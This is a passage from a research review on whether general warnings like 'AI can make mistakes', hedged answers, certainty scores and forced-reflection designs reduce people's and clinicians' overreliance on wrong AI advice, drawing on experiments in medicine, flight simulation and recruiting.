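By contrast, a larger and better-controlled experiment found that a franker warning lowered trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomised 500 US adults to see either the standard line "AI can make mistakes" below a set of scripted health conversations or a fuller account of the risks beforehand. The fuller account was a series of cards, each giving an example of a chatbot going wrong and explaining the problem. People who saw the cards trusted AI less for health information, averaging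 2.73 out of 5 compared with 3.13 for those who saw the standard line. They had less confidence in the AI's competence and honesty and were less willing to follow its advice.

If admitting flaws generally made AI seem more trustworthy, detailed admissions should not have had this effect. This is only a partial test, because the cards came from the researchers, and candour may need to come from the adviser to build trust. Participants also rated the importance of each risk shortly before answering questions about trust, so some may have guessed which answers the researchers expected.

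Zhou and colleagues had no group without any caution, so their experiment cannot show what effect the standard line has. It does suggest that a stronger message leaves people with less trust than the standard line does. The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. Confidence was slightly lower (3.85 compared with 3.97), but the difference was not significant. In written comments, many participants resolved to verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

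The researchers did not test whether anyone rejected wrong advice, which lower trust does not guarantee.

### From the public to clinicians

How well these findings apply to clinicians depends partly on how often clinicians follow wrong advice when they haven't been warned. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), the skin diagnosis study that Zewe described, compared 623 lay people with 153 primary care physicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, reports that explanations from a language model improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady, so a warning would have had many more AI-caused errors to prevent among the lay people.

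That would be a reason to expect smaller benefits in clinicians if they always behaved like the physicians in that study, but the general practitioners in Micocci and colleagues' study did not. According to Columbia DBMI, medical students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced physicians did, so a trial in students is also an imperfect guide to how experienced physicians would behave.

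The participants in the tissue-sample experiments knew nothing about medicine, but they were very good at the one task they were given. In that respect, they resembled a cardiologist who can read a heart tracing well and sees a wrong computer interpretation printed above it. They still copied the AI's mistake on about a third of the affected samples. This makes it harder to argue that clinicians are safe because they know better, at least when the software's answer appears alongside the evidence. Columbia DBMI gives some support for this worry, since physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own opinion.

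The comparison does not hold for harder problems, because participants could check a doubtful label by looking at the colours, while a doctor who doubts a chatbot's diagnosis may need to order another test, ask a specialist or consult a textbook, and may still be unsure afterwards. Clinical training gives people more ways to check an answer, so a warning could help clinicians more than patients on the same difficult case, although none of these experiments tested that.

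The warning probably had a better chance of working in these experiments than it would in a clinic. Participants in Experiments 2 and 3 spent about 14 minutes on one task, with no patients waiting, and read the warning only minutes before they needed it. The AI's mistakes followed a single pattern that an attentive person could learn. A clinician may see the same warning for months on a system whose mistakes follow no obvious pattern. On the other hand, participants risked nothing by being wrong, and a clinician who is responsible for a patient may take a warning more seriously. But responsibility can also encourage deference, because, as Vicente and Matute point out, people may follow AI advice against their own judgement for fear of being blamed if they contradict it and turn out to be wrong.

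The trial in medical students was too imprecise to rule out a reduction of a quarter, so its null result does not show that the effect disappears with training. If the benefit in Experiment 2 is real, it is most likely to appear in medicine on tasks that clinicians do well unaided, where they can see the evidence and the tool performs worse than they do. Checking an AI's misreading of a heart tracing fits that description better than judging a chatbot's argument about an uncertain diagnosis.

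## Experiments outside medicine on telling people that automation fails

The claim that instructions cannot prevent automation bias rests partly on flight simulations that psychologists ran with students in the late 1990s. In the most relevant simulation, students who had learned about automation bias beforehand followed 43% of an automated assistant's wrong directives, about a third fewer than students with ordinary instructions. Showing the word "Verify" with every directive made no significant difference.

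### A simulated cockpit with a fallible assistant

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes two experiments that used the same simulation. Participants steered with a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. An automated assistant announced these events and told them what to do. The map and gauges were on the same screen, so participants could check an instruction with a glance, but a gauge left the red zone after ten seconds if nobody responded.

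Eighty students took part in the first experiment, and half of them used the assistant. The researchers told this half that the assistant was not completely reliable, that it could miss events or give faulty information, and that the other instruments were always accurate. Over about an hour, the assistant failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

Students with the assistant missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%, although the instruments on the screen contradicted every one. Overall, though, students with the assistant responded correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it, so ignoring it altogether would have made them less accurate.

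Nearly all of these students had taken in the warning. Only three of the 40 later reported that the assistant was fully reliable. On average, the group thought it gave correct directives 82% of the time, but the true figure was 94%. Their mistakes therefore did not come from overestimating its reliability, and a warning that lowered their estimates further would have made them less accurate.

A lower opinion of the assistant might have helped anyway. Students who thought it gave more wrong directives tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). But they gave these estimates after the session, so they may have thought the assistant was wrong more often because they looked at the gauges more and noticed more of its mistakes.

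### Training about automation bias and a prompt to verify

In the second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, making 96 crews. The researchers told everyone that the assistant was highly but not perfectly reliable. Because every group received this general warning, the experiment measures only what further instructions add to it.

A third of the crews learned that they could check directives against the instruments, and another third learned that they had to. The remaining third also had to check, but first received training on the human tendency to rely too much on automated aids, the two kinds of error this causes, and how to avoid them. Unlike the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes", that training covered the operator's own habits as well as the machine's faults.

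Crews with the ordinary instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong directives, those who had to check followed 3.31, and those who also had the training followed 2.59. Skitka reports that the trained crews did better than both other groups, but the published means and standard deviations clearly support only the comparison with the ordinary instructions. With 32 crews in each group, training reduced the number of wrong directives followed by 1.25 compared with the ordinary instructions (95% interval about 0.3 to 2.2). Compared with crews who only had to check, the reduction was 0.72, with an interval from about 0.2 more errors to 1.6 fewer. The same figures imply an F statistic of about 3.8 for the effect of training (p near 0.03). The reported F is 12.80, which would be much stronger evidence.

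Telling crews that they must check may also have reduced errors. These crews made about half an error fewer, out of six, than crews given the ordinary instructions, with an interval from 0.4 more errors to 1.4 fewer. That range includes both no effect and a reduction of more than a third.

Half of the crews in each group saw the word "Verify" with every directive, whether the directive was right or wrong. Nothing else in either experiment was as similar to the second sentence of ChatGPT's warning. Skitka reports that the prompt had no effect but does not give the averages for crews with and without it. With 48 crews in each condition, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a reduction only if the prompt removed at least about a third of the errors. The result is good evidence that the prompt did not solve the problem, but the experiment could easily have missed a smaller reduction.

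None of the instructions significantly reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's journal article on the experiment, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), also concludes that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. That pattern is plausible, but the experiment could reliably detect only a drop of about two-thirds or more in omission errors, so it does not show that training works for one kind of error and fails for the other. An account of concurrent studies with students and professional pilots reports that training about automation bias reduced students' omission errors. The commonly cited evidence that training affects the two kinds of error differently is therefore weaker than the evidence that both persisted after every kind of instruction.

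Working in pairs did not help either. The second student shared responsibility for monitoring the instruments but also had to work through a sheet of multiplication problems, which imitated a co-pilot's other duties. A second reader in a busy clinic might be similarly distracted, though a radiologist who reads a scan independently is in a better position than a co-pilot who watches the same automated assistant as the pilot.

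These results fit Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that instructions cannot prevent automation bias, if "prevent" means "eliminate". Cutting commission errors by a third would still be a large benefit in medicine, but that reduction required an explanation of the errors and how to avoid them, given minutes before the task.

### Recruiters who checked more

The flight simulation studies measured errors but not how often people checked the instruments. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) recorded checking directly. Its 93 participants, mostly psychology students, acted as recruiters and chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated how well each applicant suited the job. For each job, the researchers planted three mistakes in the ratings. Two applicants had high ratings but did not meet an essential requirement, and a third was underrated because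 the software did not recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these mistakes only by opening an applicant's own pages.

One group received basic instructions. A second group also read that AI had evaluated the applications, that errors "might occur" in similar systems, and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. Like ChatGPT's line, this warning combines a claim with an instruction. But the second group also read a short explanation of how the software worked, which may have had its own effect.

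The warned group checked more on some measures. For the first job, they opened an average of 15 pages of detail about applicants' education, abilities and personality, while the group with basic instructions opened 8. For the second job, they spent 32 seconds on transcripts of a chatbot's interviews with applicants, compared with 15. But only four of 18 such comparisons were statistically significant, and three of those were about the transcripts, which did not contain the planted mistakes. The warned group spent no more time than the others on the main page for each applicant.

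The extra checking did not clearly lead to better choices. For the first job, the warned group found an average of 4.39 of the five correct applicants, and the group with basic instructions found 4.10. The interval for the difference runs from about 0.1 fewer correct choices in the warned group to 0.7 more. For the second job, the averages were 4.39 and 4.46, and the interval runs from about 0.5 fewer to 0.3 more.

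The study could easily have missed a small benefit. Participants who opened more pages of detail tended to choose better, with a correlation of 0.49 for the first job. If that relationship were entirely causal, the extra pages would have led the warned group to about 0.25 more correct choices, close to the 0.29 observed. It is probably not entirely causal, since careful people are likely to check more and choose better for other reasons too. The study was also too small. Kupfer and colleagues calculated that 90 participants would be enough to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, but a comparison between two groups of about 30 has roughly a one in three chance of detecting a difference that size.

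Warned participants rated the quality of their own decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72. Two of the four questions asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's ratings without checking. They may therefore have scored higher partly because they knew they had checked more, rather than because of false confidence.

*The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that explaining the AI's possible shortcomings did not change the relationship between how much of the available information people searched and how well they chose. The explanation could still have improved choices by making people search more, so this result leaves open whether it helped.

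### Reminding people who is responsible

A third group in the 2023 experiment read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. They reported feeling more responsible than the other groups, but did not check significantly more or choose significantly better than the group with basic instructions.

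This matters for medicine because many medical cautions are mainly statements that the clinician is responsible. Kupfer and colleagues had expected a benefit because Skitka's group had found, in an earlier flight-simulation study, that making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. Similarly, in the first cockpit experiment described above, students who felt that the assistant had taken over some of their responsibility followed more of its wrong directives (correlation 0.66).

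Kupfer and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. People may perform better when held accountable for how they decide than for the result, and participants in any experiment may already expect the researchers to judge them. The second reason also applies to clinicians, because doctors already know they are legally and professionally responsible for their patients and learn little from a line of text reminding them.

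### Disclaimers on chatbot answers

Fewer studies have tested fixed disclaimers on chatbot answers. The best evidence from a non-medical task is the experiment by Bo and colleagues, in which a disclaimer reminding people to verify the advice seemed to make them more selective about it on law school test questions, but did not significantly change how many they finally answered correctly. When people estimated how many beans were in a jar, the disclaimer reduced the average weight they gave the advice (p = 0.03), but their final estimates were not significantly more accurate. Half of the advice on the test questions was wrong and much of the advice on the jars was poor, so conditions were favourable for a warning to improve accuracy.

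Bo and colleagues also cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' overreliance on incorrect guidance from a language model. They use the same study as an example of making disclaimers less repetitive by working them into the conversation. The result may therefore apply more to varied reminders than to an identical line under every answer.

A warning can also make people more sceptical of AI without changing what they believe about a particular claim. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a study by Spearing and colleagues of countermeasures to AI-written misinformation, including a general disclaimer. Countermeasures that focused on the source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific pieces of misinformation. The researchers measured beliefs and willingness to share, so participants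 had no decision to check.

The review distinguishes scepticism, verification and reliance, and notes that most studies measure only reliance. This distinction helps explain the mixed results. Spearing's participants became more sceptical but were still about as easy to mislead. The warned recruiters checked more, but either checked the wrong information or benefited too little for the study to detect. A researcher who recorded only final decisions would see a null result in both cases, but the remedies would differ, because Spearing's participants would need a reason to check the claim in front of them, while the recruiters would need to know what to check.

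Making a disclaimer more prominent has not clearly helped, though the evidence is poor. In Todkar's survey, which covered finance as well as medicine and AI, readers rated the influence of a disclaimer at 3.40 out of 5 in bold and 3.23 in ordinary type. The difference was not significant, and influence was nearly the same for finance (3.27) as for medicine (3.23). None of the texts contained planted errors, so the survey could not test whether a more prominent disclaimer prevents bad decisions.

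### Seeing errors instead of reading about them

People may respond more to experiencing an error than to being told that errors occur. Kupfer and colleagues cite several process-control experiments in which participants who saw the supporting system fail during training later checked it more or relied on it less. Vicente and Matute cite studies, including Vered and colleagues (2023), in which people followed an AI's advice less after a poor first impression of its performance.

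Seeing a failure gives people more information than a general warning does, because it can show them what a mistake looks like and which instrument would have revealed it. But Vicente and Matute note that early failures can also make people too reluctant to use a system that is usually right. Seeing mistakes doesn't fully protect people either, since many participants in their tissue-sample experiments noticed the AI's mistakes and still copied them.

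### Which results apply to clinical reading

The experiments differ in what people read or heard and in how hard the advice was to check. The table leaves out the general caution that every crew in the flight simulation received.

| Experiment | Message tested | What a check required | Change in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, prompt | "Verify" with every directive | A glance at a gauge or map | Not significant |
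| Skitka, training | Spoken lesson on automation bias and an order to check | A glance at a gauge or map | About a third fewer wrong directives followed |
| Kupfer and colleagues | Written warning before the task | Opening pages about each applicant | Not significant |
| Bo and colleagues | One sentence after every answer | Working through the problem again | Mixed |

Even with the short prompt, the cockpit crews followed about half of the wrong directives, probably in part because the joystick task competed for their attention throughout. The correct answer was already on their screen, so the prompt should have worked best there if the effort of checking were the main obstacle. The recruiters had no competing task and up to ten minutes for each job, and the warning led them to check more. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that having attention to spare may matter more than having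 the evidence nearby.

The cockpit task resembles clinical reading in several ways. The assistant's occasional errors were scattered among many correct directives, and people had other work to do. They could also see the evidence themselves, as they can with a heart tracing. The unannounced events resemble cancers that mammography software fails to mark, because people must find both without an alert.

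The recruiters were more like a doctor reading an AI summary of a patient's record. They could find the evidence of the mistake, but it took several clicks, and much of the record was irrelevant to it. A clinician in that position would find it hard to follow an instruction to check "all relevant information" without already having some idea of what might be wrong.

Both tasks involved less uncertainty than a difficult diagnosis. The gauges were always accurate, and an applicant either met an essential requirement or did not, so checking could show whether the automation was right more often than it can in medicine.

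Clinicians' expertise could help them make better use of a warning. The cockpit students had at most two practice sessions, and only ten of the recruiters had any experience in human resources. But according to Skitka, automation bias also persisted among professional pilots in a related simulation with two-person crews. Pilots, like clinicians, know that their instruments can fail and have been trained to cross-check them.

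## General warnings compared with case-specific cues and required checks

If a general warning fails because it applies equally to right and wrong advice, a case-specific cue should do better. A required check, such as committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, should also do better because it makes clinicians assess something about the case themselves. The evidence for both is mixed, and little of it comes from studies of clinicians.

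### What a good flag could achieve

In the earlier worked example, an invented AI system gives 100 suggestions, of which 15 are wrong, and clinicians adopt 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Suppose the software flags 20 suggestions as doubtful, and nine of those are wrong. A flagged suggestion is wrong 45% of the time and an unflagged one 7.5% of the time. If clinicians look up every flagged suggestion they were about to adopt, they make about 15 look-ups and catch 5.4 wrong suggestions. They make about three look-ups per error prevented, compared with nine or ten when a general warning leads them to check one suggestion in five at random.

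The other six wrong suggestions have no flag, and clinicians may take a missing flag as a sign that a suggestion is safe. If they adopted 80% of those six instead of 60%, they would follow 1.2 more wrong suggestions, so the flag would still do much more good than harm. But this benefit depends on the software having lower confidence when it is wrong. If it flagged 20 suggestions at random, only three of them would be wrong on average, and the flags would not help clinicians tell which suggestions were wrong.

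Flags become less useful as they become more common. If the software flagged 80 of the 100 suggestions, including 14 of the 15 wrong ones, 17.5% of the flagged suggestions would be wrong, barely more than the 15% of all suggestions. If it flagged all 100, the flags would amount to a general warning.

### Certainty scores shown to clinicians

In a small user study reported in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), experts saw an AI model's predictions, each with an uncertainty score. They still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Even if the responses were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. The scores did not eliminate overreliance, but the study can't show whether they reduced it because it had no comparison with experts who saw no score.

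The researchers then added an explanation of what made the model uncertain. Experts became more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones that had a high uncertainty score. The effect was mixed when the model was wrong but had a low uncertainty score. In four of these instances, experts became more confident in the wrong prediction because the explanation matched their own doubts about the case.

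Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed tested showing clinicians how certain the AI was. In one, showing certainty improved diagnostic performance overall, but performance fell when the AI appeared highly certain. In the other, when the AI's certainty was low, explanations helped experts but not less experienced clinicians. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites an experiment by Tschandl and colleagues in which adding confidence scores to the AI improved diagnostic accuracy. These results are encouraging, but better overall performance does not show that clinicians rejected more wrong advice.

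Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, asked radiologists how much the AI's certainty mattered to them. In two sessions six weeks apart, four radiologists judged without AI whether 200 suspicious breast lesions were benign or malignant. In the second session, they then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, followed by its classification and its certainty as a percentage. They could change their answer after each step.

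The radiologists' accuracy rose from 75.0% to 77.8% (p = 0.045), and about 64% of their changes were correct. The AI was correct about 73% of the time, so switching at random whenever it disagreed would have been correct slightly less than half the time. The radiologists were therefore somewhat selective about when to switch. But they never saw the certainty score without the heatmap, so the study can't show which of the two helped them choose.

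Jungmann and colleagues write in their summary that willingness to change a diagnosis depended most on the AI's certainty, for all four radiologists. But in the detailed results, two of the four considered the AI's classification more important to their final answer, though all four said that certainty influenced them. The radiologists reported that a certainty of 70% to 80%, together with a plausible heatmap, led them to revise their first decision. This is evidence that a high certainty score persuades radiologists to change their diagnosis. It does not show whether a low score protects them from wrong advice, and Jungmann and colleagues did not analyse the cases where the radiologists and the AI disagreed.

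People's behavior may also differ from what they report about certainty. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, a study of question answering outside medicine, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and the quality of its explanation mattered more.

A score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers shown with 80% certainty are right about 80% of the time. The percentages in the mammography study were uncalibrated, so a radiologist who switched to the AI's answer when it showed 80% could not assume it was right that often. Modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated and can give very high scores to wrong answers. A clinician who has learned to trust high scores may therefore be more likely to accept those errors than one who has only read that AI makes mistakes.

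*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* gives some idea of how many errors a flag for unstable AI output might catch. Examiners looked for disease in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. When they wrongly changed a decision to follow incorrect AI advice, the AI's output was unstable in about 46% of cases. Showing that instability might have helped in those cases but would have given no warning in the rest. The researchers did not test such a display.

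Clinicians also have to understand the score. The review *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) notes that clinicians may ignore information about uncertainty if it is complex or fits poorly into their workflow, and treat the output as simply correct or incorrect. Similarly, the Dutch radiologists found their lung-scan tool's percentages hard to interpret.

### Chatbot answers that express doubt

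A chatbot can express doubt in words instead of a number. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 US adults eight yes-or-no medical questions of the kind a patient might type into a search engine. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI system, four of them right and four wrong. They could click on its sources or search the internet before answering.

One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. In a second group, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In a third, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no AI.

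First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised accuracy from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges had smaller, non-significant effects. Kim and colleagues conclude that the wording matters, but the evidence that first-person wording prevents more errors is weak, because accuracy did not differ significantly between the two hedged groups (73% and 68%).

The hedges were also unusual in one respect. The researchers placed them at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges looked like case-specific cues but contained no information about the case. An exploratory analysis gives accuracy separately for questions that the AI answered rightly and wrongly:

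| Group | Answers shown | Accuracy when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 78% | 65% |
| AI without hedges | All | 89% | 33% |
| First-person hedges | Unhedged | 92% | 44% |
| First-person hedges | Hedged | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal hedges | Unhedged | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal hedges | Hedged | 83% | 48% |

If a cue without information can only make people warier, it should lead them to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones, which is roughly what happened with the impersonal hedges. But participants in the first-person group did better on the AI's wrong answers than people who saw no hedges, and no worse on its right ones, even when an answer had no hedge. Converting the rates to d′, a measure of how well participants told right answers from wrong ones, gives about 0.8 for the group without hedges and 1.3 for the first-person group,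 whether or not the answer had a hedge.

A plausible explanation is that seeing doubt expressed in some answers led people to check all of them more carefully. Some participants wrote that the AI's uncertainty had prompted them to open its sources or search for themselves. In the first-person group, 34% reported doing their own internet search when an answer was hedged, compared with 23% when it was not. This partly supports the earlier argument that a message with no information about the case can still help by prompting people to check.

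Participants may have checked only because they believed the hedges were informative. In the two hedged groups, 102 of 186 people attributed the hedges to the AI's inability to answer a particular question. A few thought the AI's makers were avoiding liability or restricting medical advice. If a chatbot hedged every answer, more users would probably think this too, and the hedges would probably lose their effect. Kim and colleagues did not test this.

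The hedges were also more likely to improve overall accuracy because the AI was wrong half the time. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. With effects of that size, randomly placed hedges would reduce overall accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about 26% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 43%. These figures are uncertain and leave out any effect on unhedged answers, but they show why a result with a poor AI system may not apply to a good one. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25).

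How confident the opening phrase sounds can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but the differences are far too large to be chance. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants still agreed with 73% of the answers that had a first-person hedge. Those hedges came before a full answer with sources, and the sources may have reassured people or confirmed the answer when they checked.

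### A fixed disclaimer against highlighted doubt

Bo and colleagues compared a general warning with a case-specific cue in the same experiment. One group saw a fixed disclaimer, and another saw highlighting on the words that the language model had been least certain of. The highlighting had the least effect on reliance of the three interventions, though it should have done better than the disclaimer if information about the case mattered most. Participants who saw the highlighting also thought less of the advice. Only the disclaimer improved the balance between accepting right and wrong advice, and only on the law school test questions.

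This is weak evidence that disclaimers are better than flags. The disclaimer's benefit could be due to chance, and highlighting is a poor version of a flag because it marks uncertainty about words rather than about the answer. That uncertainty may be high where two synonyms would both fit and low where the conclusion is wrong. Readers have to know this to use the highlighting properly. The result does show that attaching a cue to a particular answer is not enough if the cue is a poor indicator of whether the answer is right.

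### Making people think before they accept

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that interrupt a quick decision so that people think about it, which they call cognitive forcing. The 199 online participants in the final sample looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

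In one forcing design, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change it. In another they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third they had to click a button to see it. The researchers compared these with two simpler designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. One of the simpler designs also stated the AI's confidence as a percentage when the AI was unsure. The results for choosing the ingredient to remove were:

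| | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by a quarter, from 64% to 48%, and recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions. But overall accuracy hardly changed, because the AI was right in three-quarters of the cases. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with the simple designs and about 67% with the forcing designs. If people had only become warier, the same reduction in overreliance would have lowered the 72% to about 57%. The forcing designs therefore seem to have made people somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but they also made people reject some right suggestions.

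On the harder task of choosing both ingredients, people followed the AI's wrong advice 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without, but the difference was not significant.

The confidence percentage did not do significantly better than the explanation alone. This is a second case where attaching doubt to particular suggestions had no clear benefit, and here a required step did better. But the three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is not strong evidence for answering first in particular.

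Answering before seeing the AI's advice is not enough for clinicians, since the GPs and dermatology physicians described earlier did so and still gave up many correct answers. It may even lower performance, as it did in the only study Jackson and colleagues reviewed that tested the order. Performance can fall even if overreliance also falls, because clinicians who keep their own answers reject some correct advice too.

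Required steps also take time. A 30-second wait on each of 100 images would add 50 minutes to a radiologist's day. Bo and colleagues tested a related design in which the language model gave its reasoning but not its answer, so participants had to work out what it was recommending. They became better at relying on their own judgement in both tasks, but took significantly more time.

People may also resist such steps. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also rated the forcing designs slightly lower on trust and preference, though not significantly. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking rated them significantly lower on both, even though forcing clearly helped this group. If a hospital required a check on every suggestion, clinicians might click through it or stop using the software.

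Buçinca and colleagues suggest requiring the extra step only in the small share of cases where it is likely to help, based partly on the AI's uncertainty. In the worked example, a 30-second wait on only the 20 flagged suggestions would take ten minutes instead of 50. The approach is attractive because it combines a flag with a required check, but the researchers did not test it, and it would miss every error the AI made confidently.

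### Choices for someone writing a warning

The writer of a general warning can choose its wording, timing and frequency, and what it tells people to do. Of these, wording has the best evidence. In the tissue-sample task, students copied fewer mistakes after reading that 20% of recommendations were wrong than after reading that 80% were right. That supports stressing errors over successes, but both messages stated a rate, so preferring "can make mistakes" to "is usually right" is a guess. A fixed caution might also work better in the first person, but that is a guess too, because Kim and colleagues tested hedges on individual answers.

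The wording of the advice may also matter. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians agreed with AI advice more often when it was phrased as an instruction than as a neutral description of the finding. A maker could therefore reduce agreement by writing "features consistent with pneumonia" instead of "treat for pneumonia". This would help only if the advice clinicians then rejected was mostly wrong.

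There is less evidence on the timing of warnings. The experiments that warned people before a task differ in too many other ways from those that put a disclaimer after each answer to compare the two. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical research in which steps at the moment of decision, including checklists and pauses, improved diagnostic accuracy more than earlier teaching about bias did. Those steps demand more of a clinician than a line of text does, so it is only an inference that warnings would also work better at that moment.

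In a survey, Todkar compared a disclaimer above a text with one below it and found no significant difference in how much readers felt it had influenced them. The disclaimer above the text originally had a red border, which Todkar removed after a pilot because it was distracting. That border may have been the feature most likely to make readers notice the disclaimer.

Whether to show a warning once or repeatedly is almost entirely guesswork. Todkar attributes the failure of disclaimers partly to habituation, but the survey took less than ten minutes and did not vary how often people had seen a disclaimer. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment saw at most four hedged answers. A direct test would randomise clinicians to see the same warning on every case, on every tenth case or only on the first, and follow them for weeks. Clinicians might keep paying attention to a warning they see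 less often, but they might also forget it.

Finally, a warning can include an instruction. The word "Verify" made no significant difference in the flight simulation, perhaps because participants weren't told what to verify or where. "Compare this dose with the drug reference" would be easier to follow, and the participants who responded to hedges by opening links or searching had an obvious place to look. But the medical students in the prescribing experiment still followed most of the false alerts after being instructed to check a specific drug reference. That experiment had no group with a vaguer instruction, so the specific one may still have reduced the number of false alerts they followed.

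## Warnings in deployed products, device labels and law

Few products give clinicians an instruction as specific as "compare this dose with the drug reference". ChatGPT's line tells users to check "important info" but not what to check it against. It still warns of error more plainly than the 2025 footer on OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, or the US clearance text for the mammography software MammoScreen 4, both of which are mostly about who makes the decision.

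Some clinicians may see no fixed warning. The warning under ChatGPT's answers is part of OpenAI's own website and app. A hospital that connects a language model to its records system decides what to display around the output. If the hospital adds no warning, clinicians can see only those the model includes in its answers, if any.

### Disclaimers inside chatbot answers

Newer AI models include medical disclaimers in fewer of their answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions of the kind patients search for, asking each question three times. They looked for explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. These appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from 2023 models,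 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models.

The starting figure is less reliable than the final one because the 2022 data come from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. About three-fifths of its disclaimers were in answers about mental health, where 80.7% of answers had one. For questions about medication safety and drug interactions, which are closer to what a prescriber might ask, only 0.3% of answers had one, so that rate could hardly fall.

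The researchers also submitted 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin images. They report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% of answers in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure does not fit their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The other three models from 2025 included almost none, so a simple average of all four is about 10%. Disclaimers still declined, most clearly across successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which included one for 11.7% of mammograms in the May 2024 version, 1.7% in the August version and none in the November version.

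Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, seems to contradict this, but most of the difference probably comes from what each study counted. Four models answered 227 real patient queries in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers advised seeing a medical professional. Fewer than 1% had neither a disclaimer nor a referral. Sharma and colleagues left out advice to consult a doctor because it does not describe the model's limits, whereas Reis put disclaimers and referrals on one scale and recorded only the highest level in each answer.

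| Statement | Counted by Sharma and colleagues? | Counted by Reis? | Warns that the answer may be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am not a doctor" in the answer | Yes | Yes | Not directly |
| "See your doctor" in the answer | No | Yes | No |
| "ChatGPT can make mistakes" below the chat window | No | No | Yes |

The last row matters most here because both teams used the models through programming interfaces, where the fixed line never appears. Neither result therefore shows that users of the ChatGPT website see fewer general warnings than before.

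The statements that remain common are also of little use to a clinician. Advice to see a doctor may send a patient to someone who can catch the mistake, but a doctor who reads it is already the person it refers to. Both studies used questions from patients, and models may answer clinicians differently. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so the current rate is unknown.

Sharma and colleagues consider the decline a safety concern and want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the case. However, in their data for images, the models that diagnosed more accurately included fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). General wariness is less useful with a more accurate model, so losing disclaimers as accuracy improves may do less harm than the decline alone suggests. The correlation could also reflect time, since newer models tend to be more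 accurate and to include fewer disclaimers.

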